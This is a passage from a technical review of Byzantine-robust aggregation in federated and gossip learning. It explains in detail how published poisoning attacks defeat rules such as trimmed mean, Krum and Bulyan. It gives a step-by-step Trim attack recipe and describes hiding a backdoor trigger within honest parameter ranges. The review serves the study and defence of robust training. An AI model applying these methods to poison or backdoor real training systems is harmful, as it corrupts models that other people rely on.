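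Krum did much better with two attackers among four clients, with an average error of 24.0, although its guarantee doesn't cover that case. The result probably depends on the attackers not coordinating. With four clients and a budget of one, Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour. If the two attackers sent identical updates, both updates would score zero, and Krum would choose one of them.

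### Trimming by distance

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, however close they are to the rest, while distance-based trimming drops only the b farthest messages. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study a version for networks called the geometric trimmed sum. The receiver takes the difference between each neighbour's value and its own, drops the b largest differences (ignoring sign), adds up the rest and moves its value by a fraction of the total.

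Suppose a receiver at 0 has one attacker and four honest neighbours, at −3, −1, 1 and 2. With b = 1, it drops the message farthest from its own value and sums the differences that remain. The honest differences sum to −1. If the attacker sends 3.1, the receiver drops that message and the sum stays at −1. If the attacker sends 2.9, the receiver drops the honest −3 instead, and the sum of −1, 1, 2 and 2.9 is 4.9.

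The table shows the receiver's estimate after it averages its own value with those that survive trimming. In the right-hand column, the receiver trims by rank instead, removing the highest and lowest of its neighbours' values. The honest average is −0.2.

| Attacker sends | Trimming by distance | Trimming by rank |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | −0.2 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 3.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
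| 1000 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Trimming by distance gives a perfect result against wild values, but does worse than trimming by rank against a well-chosen value. It also isn't monotone, since raising the attacker's message from 2.9 to 3.1 lowers the result. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing the exact threshold, which is the distance from the receiver to its farthest honest neighbour. An attacker who sees the honest values can calculate it. One who is unsure does better to aim low, because sending 2.5 still brings the sum to 4.5 out of a maximum of 5, while overshooting by any amount achieves nothing.

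Gaucher and colleagues find the threshold by search. For each honest receiver separately, their simulated attackers try different distances and keep the one that moves the receiver's sum farthest from the honest sum. They explain that a trimming rule removes a badly designed attack, leaving ordinary training with no corruption, so testing with such an attack makes the defence look better than it is. Their explanation is exactly right for trimming by distance when the b attackers are the b farthest neighbours. It doesn't hold for the trimmed mean, where the two discarded 1000s still moved the estimate from 4 to 5.

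Trimming by distance doesn't guarantee that surviving values lie within the honest range. A false value that survives is no farther from the receiver than the farthest honest neighbour, but it can be on the opposite side, and it can pull the receiver's new value outside the honest range too. In the example, the honest neighbours are at −3, 0 and 0, the receiver is at 0 and the attacker is at 2.9. The receiver drops −3, keeps 2.9 and moves to 0.725. Both 2.9 and 0.725 are above every honest value.

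Gaucher and colleagues don't require agents to stay inside the range. They ask for a smaller average squared distance to the honest mean, which they consider enough for training. Their reason is the cost of the stricter requirement when each agent holds a whole vector. To keep every agent within the region spanned by the honest vectors, an iterative method needs at least (d + 2)b + 1 agents, where d is the number of parameters. That means 1,003 agents for a model with only 1,000 parameters and a single attacker. (The coordinate-wise trimmed mean avoids this cost by guaranteeing less: each coordinate stays in its own range, but the combined vector may still lie outside the region.)

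### Trimming around the receiver's own value

The rule of LeBlanc and colleagues also trims by rank, but it removes at most b values above the receiver's own value and at most b below it. The range result still holds, with the receiver's own value counted among the honest ones.

The receiver's estimate is not monotonic in the attacker's message, because a larger message can produce a lower estimate. Suppose the receiver holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold −1 and −2, there is one attacker, and b = 1. If the attacker sends 5, the receiver cuts 5 from above and −2 from below, then averages −1 with its own 0 to get −0.5, the same value it would reach with no attacker. If the attacker sends 0, the receiver keeps the message because it equals the receiver's own value. It cuts only −2 and averages −1, 0 and 0 to get −0.33.

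The honest average is −1, so the receiver's estimate is too high in both cases. Most of that error comes from the trimming rule, which discards the honest value −2 whether or not anyone attacks. The attacker adds only 0.17 to the error. It does this by sending the receiver's own value back to it, whereas attackers are usually pictured sending outliers. An attacker can do this to several receivers at once only if it can send each of them a different message.

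### Why the leverage shrinks, and what keeps it alive

The largest push depends only on the differences between honest values. If the seven workers held 3.7, 3.8 and so on up to 4.3, the same two attackers could move the estimate by 0.1 instead of 1. If all seven held the same value, the attackers could not move it at all. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) proves a similar bound for whole vectors, where the squared error is at most a multiple of the honest spread.

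When agents only gossip, averaging can bring the honest values together, and the attacker's influence shrinks as they converge. In training, the honest messages may never agree. Suppose that seven honest workers' data favour parameter values of 1 to 7, and that each worker's loss is half the squared distance from its favoured value. The average loss is lowest at 4, where the honest gradients are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. These average zero, so the server should stop there. If two attackers send 1000, the server trims both of those values but also trims −3 and −2. The remaining gradients average 1, so the server steps away from the best model. The honest gradients differ as much at the optimum as anywhere else, so the attackers have as much influence there as they had at the start.

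This lasting disagreement is called heterogeneity, and trimming handles it badly even when everyone is honest. Sundaram and Gharesifard consider a network of n honest agents in which a minority prefer a value a and the rest prefer 0. If every agent hears every other and the minority has b members, the trimming rule makes everyone settle at 0, although the best compromise is (b/n) × a. The rule treats a minority with unusual data the same way as a group of liars of the same size.

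Heterogeneity may also partly explain why a single attacker did so much harm in the aircraft-engine experiment. Two of the four clients had engines with one kind of fault, and the other two had engines with two kinds. The attacker was one of the clients with both kinds, so only one honest client had data on the second fault. A rule that cuts extremes is likely to cut that client often. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

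Gradient noise has a similar effect even when all workers draw their data from the same source, because each computes its gradient on a finite sample. Yin and colleagues showed that for a standard class of problems (strongly convex losses) no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the Byzantine share, m is the number of workers and n is the number of data points each worker has. The first term is the attackers' contribution. Giving every worker four times as much data halves it. Recruiting more workers does nothing for it if the Byzantine share stays the same, although it does shrink the second term. Honest agents can also reduce the noise by averaging their own gradients over recent rounds, a technique called momentum that Gaucher and colleagues use. Neither remedy does anything about heterogeneity, because a worker with unusual data will measure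 its unusual gradient more precisely.

When honest agents differ enough, trimming can do worse than no defence against a mild attack. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained a classifier for handwritten digits on a network of ten agents, each with examples of only one digit. One agent had false labels, with every digit d relabelled as 9 − d, but otherwise followed the algorithm. On one of the two networks tested, a plain weighted average was clearly more accurate than the trimmed mean and four other robust rules. The poisoned agent had limited influence on the plain average because it computed its messages from real images with wrong labels. The result is a reason to worry about differences between honest agents, but it is a poor reason to give up trimming, because an attacker free to send any number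 would have ruined the plain average with one message.

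## How do attacks on a central server choose their values?

Most published attacks on a server build the false message in the same way:

false message = μ + γp

Here μ is the average of the honest messages (or the attacker's estimate of it), p is the direction of the push and γ is its size. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes two widely used attacks in this form. Attacks differ in their choice of p and in how they find γ. Some calculate γ with a formula that doesn't depend on the server's rule, while others run the rule on trial messages and keep the largest γ that works.

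### A small shift in every parameter

Early defences assumed that a harmful message must lie far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed staying close instead. For each parameter j, all the Byzantine workers report

vⱼ = μⱼ + zσⱼ

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the honest values. They send the same message whatever rule the server uses.

The value of z comes from a head count. If there are n workers and b of them are Byzantine, the attackers lack a majority by s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b workers. They therefore choose a value that about s honest workers will exceed. Those s workers and the attackers then outnumber the rest, which makes the attackers' value the median. Assuming that values follow a normal distribution, z solves

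Φ(z) = (n − s)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z standard deviations. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, s = 26 − 24 = 2. The right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, so z = 1.75.

The formula mistakenly divides by all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest ones can exceed the attackers' value by chance. The probability that at least two of them lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean is only about 28%. Dividing by 26 instead gives z ≈ 1.42. The mistake doesn't weaken an attack on the median itself, because raising the attackers' value never lowers the median.

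The attacker does not need to know the rule or the honest workers' data. If all workers draw their data from the same source, the attacker can compute μ and σ from what the corrupted workers would have sent if they were honest.

Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 workers. On CIFAR10, they corrupted 20% of the workers and used z = 1. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. Under attack, it lost 28% of that accuracy with plain averaging, 45% with a form of trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. The methods ranked in the same order on MNIST, so having no defence worked best in both tests. Baruch and colleagues point out that a server still can't safely go without a defence, because an attacker could use one worker to ruin the plain average and the others to make the small shift.

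These experiments test a shift of one standard deviation, which is larger than the formula allows. For 10 attackers among 51 workers, the formula gives z ≈ 0.49.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the same narrow range. The attacker trains a model to misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner, then moves each parameter back to within zσ of the honest mean. With z = 0.2 and 12 corrupted workers, the CIFAR10 model misclassified 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but 7% under plain averaging.

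### When hiding pays

The "trimmed mean" in these experiments keeps the n − 2b values nearest to the median, as Bulyan does in its second stage, whereas the rule of Yin and colleagues cuts b values from each end. Baruch and colleagues treat the two versions as interchangeable, but an attacker should distinguish between them.

The rule of Yin and colleagues is monotone, meaning that a higher input never lowers the result. In one coordinate and one round, an attacker therefore can't raise the estimate more by hiding a value among the honest ones than by sending one above them all. If the honest values are the integers 1 to 7, two attackers who both send 6.9 raise the estimate to 4.98, while sending values above 7 would raise it to the maximum of 5.

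Keeping the values nearest to the median is not monotone, so attackers can sometimes raise the estimate more by sending smaller values. If both attackers send 1000, the median is 5, the server keeps 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the estimate is again 5. If both send 6.9, the median is still 5, but their values are nearer to it than 3 or 7. The server therefore keeps 4, 5, 6 and both 6.9s, and the estimate rises to 5.76.

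The difference is large in a setting like the CIFAR10 experiment. The table gives the approximate shift in each parameter when 10 of 51 workers are Byzantine, the honest values are normally distributed, and the model has many parameters.

| Rule | All attackers send μ + σ | All attackers send huge values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.20σ | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, cutting 10 from each end | 0.30σ | 0.41σ |
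| Mean of the 31 values nearest the median | 0.50σ | 0.19σ |
| Krum | 1σ | none on average |

The left-hand column helps explain why plain averaging did best and Krum worst. Krum does badly because it returns a single message. When it selects one of the attackers' identical copies, the server applies the whole shift without averaging it with honest messages.

Hiding may still be worthwhile against the ordinary trimmed mean. A server might record whose values it keeps trimming and expel those workers, or the attacker might not know which rule the server uses. In both cases, the attacker accepts a smaller push in each round for another benefit, such as more rounds in which to push.

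### Reversing the gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, objected to the way theorems measured robustness. A typical guarantee says that the server's estimate lies within some distance of the honest average. Near the end of training the true gradient is close to zero, so an estimate can be near it and still point the opposite way. The server then steps uphill. They asked instead that the inner product of the true gradient and the expected estimate should not be negative, and designed an attack to make it negative. Every Byzantine worker sends

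−εμ

which is the honest average reversed and multiplied by ε. The attacker has to know μ and roughly which kind of rule the server uses, because rules differ in whether a large or a small ε does more damage.

An attack on the median needs a large ε. In one of their examples, the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1. The same reasoning applies to the trimmed mean. Suppose seven honest gradients run from −2.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1, averaging 0.5. Two attackers who send anything below −2.5 bring the trimmed mean to −0.5, and the server steps uphill. If the honest gradients are 1 to 7, the same attack only lowers the estimate from 4 to 3, so the server still moves downhill, but more slowly.

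For the median, they proved that a reversal is possible once the gradient in every coordinate is small compared with the honest workers' noise. With 13 honest workers and 12 attackers, "small" means below 0.29 standard deviations of that noise. A model that trains well will eventually reach this point, unless the noise shrinks too.

An attack on Krum needs a small ε, because Krum rejects messages that are far from the others. In a second example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each false message has two exact copies among its four nearest neighbours, and its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1.

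Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with 25 workers and began the attack after training had started. With 12 attackers, the median failed when ε was 0.1 or 10, and training made no progress even when ε was 0 and the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed when ε was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, but not when it was 10. This explains why Blanchard and colleagues, who tested a very long reversed gradient, had found Krum safe against a similar attack.

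These are close to the largest numbers of attackers that the rules can tolerate, so the results are weak evidence about systems where only a few per cent of workers are attackers. For ε = 0.1, the theorem for Krum requires more than 884 honest workers, but the experiment had 14. Krum failed anyway, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are much stricter than necessary.

*SoK* (2025), a benchmarking study of poisoning attacks and defences, still cites the attack. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* earlier used ε = 0.1, a mild version that works better against Krum than against the median.

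### One large change among a million small ones

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) found another weakness in Krum. Krum compares messages by the distance between them, and this distance doesn't show whether two messages differ slightly in every coordinate or enormously in one.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and each value in an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest gradients are then about 0.01 × √2,000,000 ≈ 14.1 apart, while the honest average is only about 10 from a typical honest gradient. An attacker can therefore start at the average and add 10 to a single coordinate. By Pythagoras's theorem, the false message is then about √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 from a typical honest gradient, no farther than honest gradients are from each other, but one of its values is wrong by a thousand standard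 deviations.

The message has the form

B(γ) = μ + γE

where E is 1 in the chosen coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The attacker estimates the largest γ that the rule will accept, and all the Byzantine workers send the same B. That limit grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. Against Krum it also grows with the number of attackers, because identical messages improve each other's scores. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker but note that one honestly computed gradient might be a good enough substitute for μ.

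In the MNIST experiment, 27 of 57 workers attacked for the first 50 epochs only. The attack made the model useless under both Krum and GeoMed, a rule that selects the message with the smallest total distance to the others, and neither model had recovered 950 epochs after the attack ended. In the CIFAR10 experiment, 18 of 39 workers attacked throughout training. Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at epoch 1000, and GeoMed never produced a useful model.

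In another MNIST test, with 9 attackers among 39 workers, both rules failed when the initial step size was 1. They withstood the attack when the initial step size was 0.2, but training was very slow.

The trimmed mean is a poor target for this attack. It handles each coordinate separately, so it would cut the huge value, limit the damage in that coordinate to the usual shift, and leave the other 999,999 almost unchanged. El Mhamdi and colleagues used the same idea in Bulyan, their remedy for the attack, and in their tests it performed as well as averaging the honest gradients alone. Baruch and colleagues then attacked Bulyan with a small change in every coordinate instead of a huge change in one. Bulyan remains in use despite their attack and appears in the 2026 platform survey by Chen and colleagues.

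### The Trim and Krum attacks

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, treats each rule as a separate optimisation problem. The workers in this setting send whole models instead of gradients. Let w be the model that the server would compute without an attack and w′ the one it computes with it. Let sⱼ be +1 if parameter j would have risen in this round and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses the false messages to maximise

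Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

This sum is largest when the attack drags every parameter as far as possible against the direction in which training would have moved it.

For the trimmed mean, monotonicity gives the exact solution. An attacker with full knowledge proceeds as follows in each round:

1. Compute what the server would do without an attack, and note for each parameter whether it would rise or fall.
2. Find the largest and smallest honest values of that parameter.
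3. If the parameter would fall, choose values above the honest maximum. If it would rise, choose values below the minimum.
4. Draw those values at random from a range that starts at the honest extreme and ends at double or half of it, so that they don't stand out.

Suppose the current value of a parameter is 3.5 and the seven honest workers send the values 1 through 7. Without an attack, training would raise the parameter to about 4. The two attackers therefore send numbers drawn from between 0.5 and 1, the trimmed mean becomes 3, and the parameter falls.

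With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the honest extremes from the models the corrupted workers would have sent if they were honest. It must also guess each sⱼ by checking whether the average of these models is above or below the current model. For a neural network on MNIST, these guesses were right for 76% of parameters with 100 workers and for 72% with 50. If all pushes are equal in size, and 76% go the right way and 24% the wrong way, the net effect is about half that of the full attack.

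Krum needs a different attack because it returns one message whole. The attacker tries to get it to return

w₁′ = w_Re − λs

where w_Re is the model that the server last sent out and s is the list of all the sⱼ. The other attackers send near-copies to support this message. Fang and colleagues derive an upper limit for λ, start there, and halve it until Krum selects the false model. With partial knowledge, the attacker runs the same search against the corrupted workers' own honest models, adding more copies if Krum won't select the first.

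They tested both attacks with 20 of 100 workers compromised and with data that differed between groups of workers. The table shows the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong.

| Task and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 52 |
| MNIST, logistic regression, Krum | 14 | 72 | 80 |
| MNIST, neural network, trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 |
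| MNIST, neural network, Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| Tissue images, neural network, trimmed mean | 17 | 69 | 69 |
| Tissue images, neural network, Krum | 29 | 73 | 81 |

Random messages drawn from the honest distribution had almost no effect on the two MNIST models. Knowing the honest models made a large difference to attacks on the trimmed mean on MNIST, but little to attacks on Krum. On images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, this knowledge did not change the trimmed mean's error.

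The direction of the push mattered more than its size. Fang and colleagues also tried a version that moved each parameter as far as possible from its honest result, up or down, whichever was farther. In a single round, this moves the model at least as far as the directed attack does. But under the trimmed mean, it left the logistic regression with an error of 10%, no worse than without an attack, while the directed attack raised the error to 52%. The distance an attack moves the estimate can therefore be a poor measure of the harm it does.

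The attacks are quite specific to the aggregation rules they target. With partial knowledge, the Krum attack raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, and the Trim attack didn't affect Krum at all. But the Trim attack carried over to the median, which, like the trimmed mean, is monotone in each coordinate, and raised its error from 13% to 20%. The Krum attack also carried over to Bulyan, raising its error from 14% to 36%.

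On a smaller MNIST sample, the Trim attack with full knowledge raised plain averaging's error from 10% to 69%, and the trimmed mean's from 12% to 32%. The attack can send values up to twice the honest maximum, which the trimmed mean discards but plain averaging counts in full. Baruch and colleagues had found plain averaging the safest defence because their attackers stayed close to the honest mean. The ranking of defences therefore depends heavily on the attack.

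Both attacks remain standard. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, used them to test defences in which a server holds a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that agree with it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the Trim attack reduced the accuracy of FLTrust, the older of these defences, from 63.8% to 43.0%. It reduced the accuracy of their own version, which keeps a clean dataset for each group of similar clients, from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without the attack. This is a weak test because they trained for only 200 rounds on this dataset, but it is another case where an attack built for trimming did less damage to an undefended server.

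### Searching for the largest scale

The halving search stops at the first λ that Krum accepts, which may be little more than half the largest it would accept. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced it with a finer search. Their attacker starts from μ, fixes a direction p, and lowers γ until the filter accepts the message. It then raises and lowers γ in ever smaller steps to approach the largest value the filter accepts.

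In the example with six honest workers from *Fall of Empires*, the attackers sent −0.1, but Krum would have accepted anything down to −0.22. If the six values are changes to the current model, the attack by Fang and colleagues starts at its upper limit of 0.73 and halves it twice to reach 0.18. Krum accepts −0.18, so the attack stops there, while the finer search continues almost to −0.22.

At that point the squared error is 5.7 times the variance of the honest values. Bareilles and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for a closely related version of Krum, the squared error cannot exceed about 11.7 times that variance when three of nine workers are Byzantine. The attack is therefore consistent with this bound, which is high enough to allow a good deal of damage.

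Shejwalkar and Houmansadr offer three directions: the reversed average, the reversed signs of the average, and the negative of the standard deviations. They choose whichever works best on the dataset. For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, they look for the largest γ at which the selection step keeps all the false messages, because each false message it keeps also displaces an honest one.

When 20% of clients were malicious and the attacker knew all honest updates, this attack reduced Krum's accuracy on MNIST by 33.9 points, compared with 20.5 for the older Krum attack. It reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 11.0 points on MNIST and 23.4 on the Purchase shopping records, compared with 1.2 and 1.8 for the Trim attack.

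Against the trimmed mean, the negative of the standard deviations does more damage than the Trim attack, even though the Trim attack already pushes against training as hard as possible in each coordinate and round. The extra damage probably comes from the choice of direction. The Trim attack reverses the current gradient, so it may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next, while the negative of the standard deviations pushes every parameter down in every round.

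Fang and colleagues also gave their clients dissimilar data, which leaves attackers more room to manipulate the result. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr mostly used similar data for all clients, and they acknowledge that the Trim attack is effective in the setting it was designed for.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also attacked two defences that Fang and colleagues had proposed. The server computes the model with and without each update, tests both on a small validation set, and removes the updates that do the most harm. One of these defences had completely undone the Trim attack, bringing the trimmed mean's error back to 12%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr showed that sending enormous updates defeats the scoring. The robust rule discards all of these updates, so leaving one out barely changes the model, and each gets about the same score as an honest update. They conclude that the defences are "fundamentally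 broken". But their argument only holds if the server takes a plain average of the remaining updates. In the original proposal, the server applies a robust rule to them again, which could discard the enormous updates a second time.

### When the rule is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can't test messages against it. But most rules discard whatever lies far from the rest, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the spread of the honest messages to limit how far a malicious message lies from them.

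In the **Min-Max** attack, γ is as large as possible while the false message is no farther from any honest message than the two most distant honest messages are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Here v is the false message and the gᵢ are the honest ones. The **Min-Sum** attack limits the total squared distance instead:

Σᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Min-Sum is the stricter of the two limits and keeps the message closer to the average. An attacker who can't see the honest updates computes both limits from the corrupted clients' own updates.

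Min-Max can place its false message roughly as far from the average as the attack on a single coordinate can. In the model with a million parameters, that distance is about 10. El Mhamdi and colleagues put all of it into one parameter, which moves by a thousand standard deviations. If the attacker spreads it evenly instead, every parameter moves by 0.01, or one standard deviation, which is the same false message that *A Little Is Enough* would send with z ≈ 1. For 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the formula of Baruch and colleagues gives z ≈ 0.47, so Min-Max moves each parameter about twice as far. That may explain most of the extra damage it does.

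On CIFAR10, with one neural network and an attacker who couldn't see the honest updates, the small shift of Baruch and colleagues reduced accuracy by 30.0 points and the attack of Fang and colleagues reduced it by 11.8. An attack fitted to the known rule reduced accuracy by 45.6 points, and one designed without knowing the rule reduced it by 44.5. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) builds on these earlier attacks with one aimed at Krum's selection step, for an attacker who knows the rule but can't see the honest updates.

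## How can an attacker steer each neighbour differently on a network?

Suppose each of nine agents receives values from all the others. Three of the agents are Byzantine. Of the six honest agents, three hold 0 and three hold 1. In each round, every honest agent ranks all nine values, including its own, drops the three highest and the three lowest (b = 3), and adopts the average of the remaining three.

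The attackers send +10 to the agents at 1. Each of these agents sees 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10, keeps the three 1s and stays at 1. The attackers send −10 to the agents at 0, which keep the three 0s and stay at 0. The next round starts from the same values, so the attackers can keep the two groups apart forever.

If the attackers send +10 to everyone instead, all six honest agents compute their updates from the same nine values, so they all move to 1. They agree after one round, but on a value 0.5 above the honest average. Attackers who can only broadcast therefore can't keep these groups apart.

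| Attackers (and b) | Sent to agents at 0 | Sent to agents at 1 | Honest values after one round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | +10 | 0 and 1 | no change |
| 3 | +10 | +10 | all at 1 | no change |
| 2 | −10 | +10 | 0.25 and 0.75 | the gap halves each round |
| 2 | +10 | +10 | all at 0.75 | no change |

With two attackers, splitting the groups does less harm than pushing everyone the same way. The split only slows the honest agents, which still approach the correct average of 0.5. With three attackers, either attack leaves each honest agent 0.5 away from the correct average. Gaucher and colleagues proved that when everyone hears everyone, no method can guarantee an improvement if three in nine agents are attackers.

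The attackers don't need values as large as 10. They can send 1 to the agents at 1 and 0 to the agents at 0, and the trimmed mean still keeps both groups at their current values. This attack also works against distance-based trimming. That defence would discard the 10s, but it keeps values equal to the receiver's own and drops the other group's values instead.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* describes a similar standstill for clipping with one threshold for the whole network. One honest agent holds 1, and the others hold 0. If the attackers send 0 to everyone, the only differences on the network are those between the lone agent and its honest neighbours. The rule must clip at least as many differences as there are links to attackers. If the attackers have more links than the lone agent has honest neighbours, the threshold falls to zero and no honest agent changes its value.

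### Gossip plus a disturbance

Gaucher and colleagues write a round of robust gossip as ordinary gossip among the honest agents plus a disturbance:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)) + η eᵢ(t)

The sum runs over agent i's honest neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is the step size. The last term covers everything the attack and the filter change, including false values the filter lets through and honest values it removes.

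In the nine-agent example, averaging among the six honest agents alone would bring them all to 0.5. With three attackers, both attacks displace every honest agent by 0.5 from that value. Sending +10 to everyone displaces all six upwards by the same amount, so it moves the honest average without changing the differences between agents. The split attack displaces three upwards and three downwards, which exactly restores the gap that averaging would have closed. Because these displacements sum to zero, they affect only the differences and leave the average at 0.5.

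For each receiver, the attacker chooses a direction aᵢ and a size ζᵢ, and sends

xᵢ + ζᵢaᵢ

Attacks on a server usually start from the average of all honest messages. On a sparse network, that average may be far from any message receiver i normally receives, so Gaucher and colleagues start their attack from the receiver's own model.

### Dissensus

To see which directions cause the most disagreement, define

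D = Σ wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs of honest agents. If the step size is small, the disturbance changes the next round's D by about

2η Σᵢ ⟨gᵢ, eᵢ⟩, with gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. For a disturbance eᵢ of a given length, this product is largest when eᵢ points the same way as gᵢ, directly away from the weighted average of agent i's honest neighbours. To create as much disagreement as possible in the next round, an attacker should therefore push each agent away from that average.

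He and colleagues had already proposed this attack and called it Dissensus. Their attackers send agent i the value

xᵢ + ε gᵢ / δᵢ

where δᵢ is the total weight that agent i gives to its Byzantine neighbours. If agent i uses plain gossip and ε = 1, the push exactly cancels the pull of the honest neighbours, so the agent doesn't move. A smaller ε only slows the agents' progress towards agreement, but the false values lie closer to the receiver's own and are harder to detect. A larger ε drives the agents apart.

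In the nine-agent example with plain averaging, Dissensus with ε = 1 sends 2 to the agents at 1 and −1 to the agents at 0, and each group again stays where it is. With ε = 1.5, the messages are 2.5 and −1.5, and the gap between the groups grows by a third each round.

An earlier attack by Peng and Ling, called zero-sum, also stops gossip from making progress, but it does so by choosing false values that make the messages a receiver gets from its neighbours add up to zero. These values can be conspicuous. If the honest agents held 100 and 101 instead of 0 and 1, a zero-sum attacker would have to send about −167 to an agent at 101. Dissensus would send 102, because its message depends only on differences between honest values.

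He and colleagues say that Dissensus requires an omniscient attacker, but for any one receiver, the formula uses only the models of the receiver and its honest neighbours. A Byzantine agent hears from the receiver but may have no link to those neighbours, so it would need accomplices or a way to intercept their messages.

### Why a server is immune to it

Under a central server, all workers start each round from the same model, so the differences xᵢ − xⱼ are all zero and Dissensus has nothing to enlarge. The server also computes only one estimate, so a worker cannot push it in opposite directions for different participants.

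If attackers added up the pushes meant for different agents and sent the total to a server, the pushes would cancel, because the push on i away from j is equal and opposite to the push on j away from i. This holds when each link has the same weight in both directions and ε is the same for every agent. For the same reason, Dissensus leaves the average of the honest values unchanged under plain gossip, even as it stops the agents from agreeing.

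He and colleagues also state that if every agent hears every other, plain gossip reaches the correct consensus despite the attack. Their proof shows only that the pushes cancel, so the honest average stays correct. Individual agents may still disagree. In the nine-agent example, every agent hears every other, but the two groups stay at 0 and 1.

### Trimming can split a network without help

He and colleagues tested Dissensus on four honest agents, two holding 0 and two holding 200, where each of the two agents in the middle had a Byzantine neighbour. With the trimming budget set to the true number of Byzantine neighbours, neither the trimmed mean nor the median brought the agents closer together. The attack used a mild ε of 0.05, and the result is weak evidence of its strength because trimming can keep an agent in place even when the attacker sends a harmless value. Suppose an agent at 0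 receives 0, 200 and one value from the attacker. If the attacker's value is slightly below 0, the agent discards it and the 200 and stays at 0. If the attacker sends 0, the agent discards the 200 and one 0 and still stays at 0. He and colleagues also attribute the failure to the arrangement of the starting values.

The same weakness appeared in training on a network with no attackers. Two groups of ten agents were each fully connected inside, and a single link joined them. One group had pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. An agent at the end of the link received one model from the other group and many from its own, so the trimmed mean treated the other group's model as an outlier. Models in the first group reached only about 50% accuracy, because they never learned the other five digits. Adding a second link between the groups didn't help the trimmed mean, but it did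 better when agents also averaged the incoming models in random pairs before trimming, which makes an unusual model less extreme.

Disagreement between groups can do damage even when both have the same kind of data. On CIFAR10, again without attackers, averaging the trimmed-mean models within one group gave an accuracy of over 80%, but averaging the models of both groups gave less than 30%. The groups had found different solutions, and averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one. This may not matter for an agent that only needs a working model of its own, but an operator who expects one shared model gets a useless average.

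A thin connection is therefore a good target, because the filter already does part of the attacker's work there.

### Looking many rounds ahead

Dissensus maximises disagreement only in the next round. Gossip may quickly remove this disagreement, for example when the attack pushes apart two agents that share many neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues designed the Spectral Heterogeneity attack to create the kind of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly.

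In a small example, six honest agents form two triangles joined by one link. The agents at the ends of that link are the bridge agents, and all links have weight 1. Gossip removes differences within a triangle quickly, because each agent exchanges values with the other two directly, but it is slow to remove differences between the triangles, because all information has to cross the one link between them.

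This can be stated exactly with the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian, the matrix L that turns the list of honest values x into the list of gᵢ. An eigenvector v is a pattern of values for which Lv = μv, where μ is its eigenvalue. One round of gossip multiplies this pattern by 1 − ημ and leaves its shape unchanged. The pattern in which all agents hold the same value has μ = 0 and never shrinks. Among the others, the one with the smallest μ, called the **Fiedler vector**, shrinks most slowly.

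For the two triangles, the Fiedler vector is

(1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1)

with the bridge agents in the third and fourth places. Positive entries mark one triangle and negative entries the other, so the signs show where to cut the network. The sizes show how far each agent is from the cut. The eigenvalue is 0.44, whereas a difference between the two ordinary agents of one triangle has an eigenvalue of 3. With a step size of 0.22, the largest that Gaucher and colleagues' theory allows here, ten rounds of gossip leave 36% of a difference between the triangles but only about 0.002% of that difference inside one.

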